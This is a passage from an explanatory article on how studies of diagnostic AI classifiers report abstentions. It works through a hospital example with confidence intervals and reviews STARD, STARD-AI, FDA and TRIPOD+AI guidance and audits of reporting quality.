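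The hospital can correct it by counting each confirmed negative 4.3 times, because only 100 of the 430 negatives were confirmed. The 7 missed patients then count as about 30, which brings the sensitivity back to 90%. With only 100 confirmed negatives, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from about 82% to 95%. But even a small random sample is much better than none, because if the hospital assumed nothing about the 330 unconfirmed patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

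### The completed report for Hospital B

The main table should have a row for abstentions. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987) discusses adding such a row, which expands the usual four-cell table to six cells.

| Classifier's result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 270 | 25 | 295 |
| Negative | 30 | 400 | 430 |
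| Abstained | 200 | 75 | 275 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The rest of the report could look like this:

| Item | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and threshold | As at Hospital A, unchanged | |
| Intended abstention cap | 20% | |
| Abstention rate | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 24.7–30.3% |
| Abstention rate among the sick | 200 of 500 (40%) | 35.7–44.3% |
| Abstention rate among the healthy | 75 of 500 (15%) | 11.9–18.1% |
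| Right answers among answered patients | 670 of 725 (92.4%) | 90.5–94.3% |
| Right answers among all patients | 670 of 1,000 (67.0%) | 64.1–69.9% |
| Positive results that are right | 270 of 295 (91.5%) | 88.3–94.7% |
| Negative results that are right | 400 of 430 (93.0%) | 90.6–95.4% |
| Loss, with a cost of 0.1 per abstention | 8.25% | 6.9–9.6% |

The interval for the abstention rate comes from

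$$0.275 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{1000}}$$

The confidence interval excludes 20%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess. If the true rate at Hospital B were 20%, abstentions in 1,000 patients would average 200, with a standard deviation of about 13. The hospital had 275, almost six standard deviations above that average. The interval's lower limit is 24.7%, so the hospital should plan for at least 247 referrals per 1,000 similar patients.

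The interval doesn't show why the rate is high. Higher prevalence, more borderline patients or a different scanner could each produce a rate of 27.5%. Part of the excess could already have existed at Hospital A, because the threshold was set on 1,000 patients there, and sampling error in it could have made the hospital's long-run rate as high as about 22.5%.

The rates for sick and healthy patients are more informative. They are 40% and 15%, the same as at Hospital A, as expected if only prevalence changed. In the lung nodule study, the overall rate also fitted a change in prevalence, but the separate rates for malignant and benign nodules had both changed. Even matching rates don't rule out other changes, because two changes can cancel out within a group. For example, if Hospital B had more patients with early disease but a sharper scanner, the abstention rate among its sick patients could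 still be 40%. So the report should also describe disease severity, the patients' ages and the equipment.

### What the official guidance asks for

The main checklist for studies of diagnostic tests is *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). Under item 15, researchers should report "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled". The index test is the one under study, and the reference standard is the best available way to establish the true diagnosis. Researchers could satisfy item 15 by stating that they excluded all abstentions, without giving the number.

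The EQUATOR Network's explanation of this item, *15. Indeterminate results*, also encourages authors to always report how many results were indeterminate and why, along with any failures to complete the test. It doesn't prescribe a way to count indeterminate results, but it lists options, including a separate category, a "worst-case scenario" that treats them all as wrong (intention-to-diagnose analysis), and a "best-case scenario" that treats them all as right. For Hospital B, accuracy is 67.0% in the worst case and 94.5% in the best case. Both scenarios assume that the hospital knows the true diagnoses, unlike the limits for missing diagnoses.

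*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI with 18 new or modified items. Its checklist keeps the wording on indeterminate results, now as item 19, but has no item on abstention by the AI or on a cap. Several other items would still help readers of Hospital B's report. Under those items, the report would include a table of test results against true diagnoses, an account of how any outside data differ from the development data, and a statement of whether the system stores its outputs for later checks.

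Both checklists also ask whether the cutoffs were "pre-specified", but a pre-specified threshold isn't necessarily fixed. A protocol could specify in advance that the threshold will be reset to the 20th percentile of the new patients' scores, which would hide any excess abstentions.

The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting the number of "ambiguous" results separately for patients with and without the disease. It defines "ambiguous" as anything other than positive or negative, so unreadable results and results in a gray zone go into the same count. It also recommends reporting how many patients the study planned to test, tested, analysed and left out.

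The FDA calls it statistically inappropriate to discard ambiguous results when calculating accuracy. It suggests reporting two sets of figures, one counting these results as positive and the other as negative, but says this may not suit every study. Its guidance covers tests with two outcomes, and the FDA says the measures in it don't directly apply to tests with a third. A classifier that can abstain has a third outcome, so its makers would need to consult the agency's statisticians, as the FDA advises. The recommendations are not binding, and they set no limit on how common ambiguous results may be.

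*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) addresses models that estimate the probability of a disease or a future event. According to its glossary, evaluation data should share no patients with the data used to train, tune or select the model, and should represent the people for whom the model is intended. The glossary has no entry for abstention or indeterminate results. It defines model evaluation by how well the probabilities separate patients with and without the outcome, how well they match observed outcomes, and how clinically useful they are. A study could report the first two in full without showing how many patients a confidence threshold would leave without a prediction.

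### How often studies report abstentions

Many studies don't report even the basic counts. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well researchers followed an earlier version of STARD. Of 1,156 studies, 400 (35%) adequately reported uninterpretable, inconclusive and missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, which suggests that some reviewers applied the standard more strictly than others.

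Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, found a lower figure in the journal *European Radiology*, where only 11 of 114 studies from 2015 and 2019 explained how they had handled indeterminate results. After the journal began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017, reporting improved on most items, but the share of studies explaining indeterminate results fell from 7 of 42 in 2015 to 4 of 72 in 2019. The fall could be due to chance. Some of the other studies may have had no indeterminate results and not mentioned it.

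Among the same 114 studies, 18 gave a table comparing test results with true diagnoses, and 6 explained their sample size. Stahl and colleagues left out studies that developed a model or algorithm, so these figures may not apply to new AI classifiers.

Reports that compare tests have similar gaps. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 studies that compared two or more tests. Only 35 gave enough data to reconstruct a table of results against true diagnoses for at least one test. Of the 90 that gave several tests to the same patients, 9 showed how often two tests agreed, separately for the sick and the healthy. Without those counts, a reader can't repeat the comparison Hospital B made on the 580 patients who got an answer from both classifiers.
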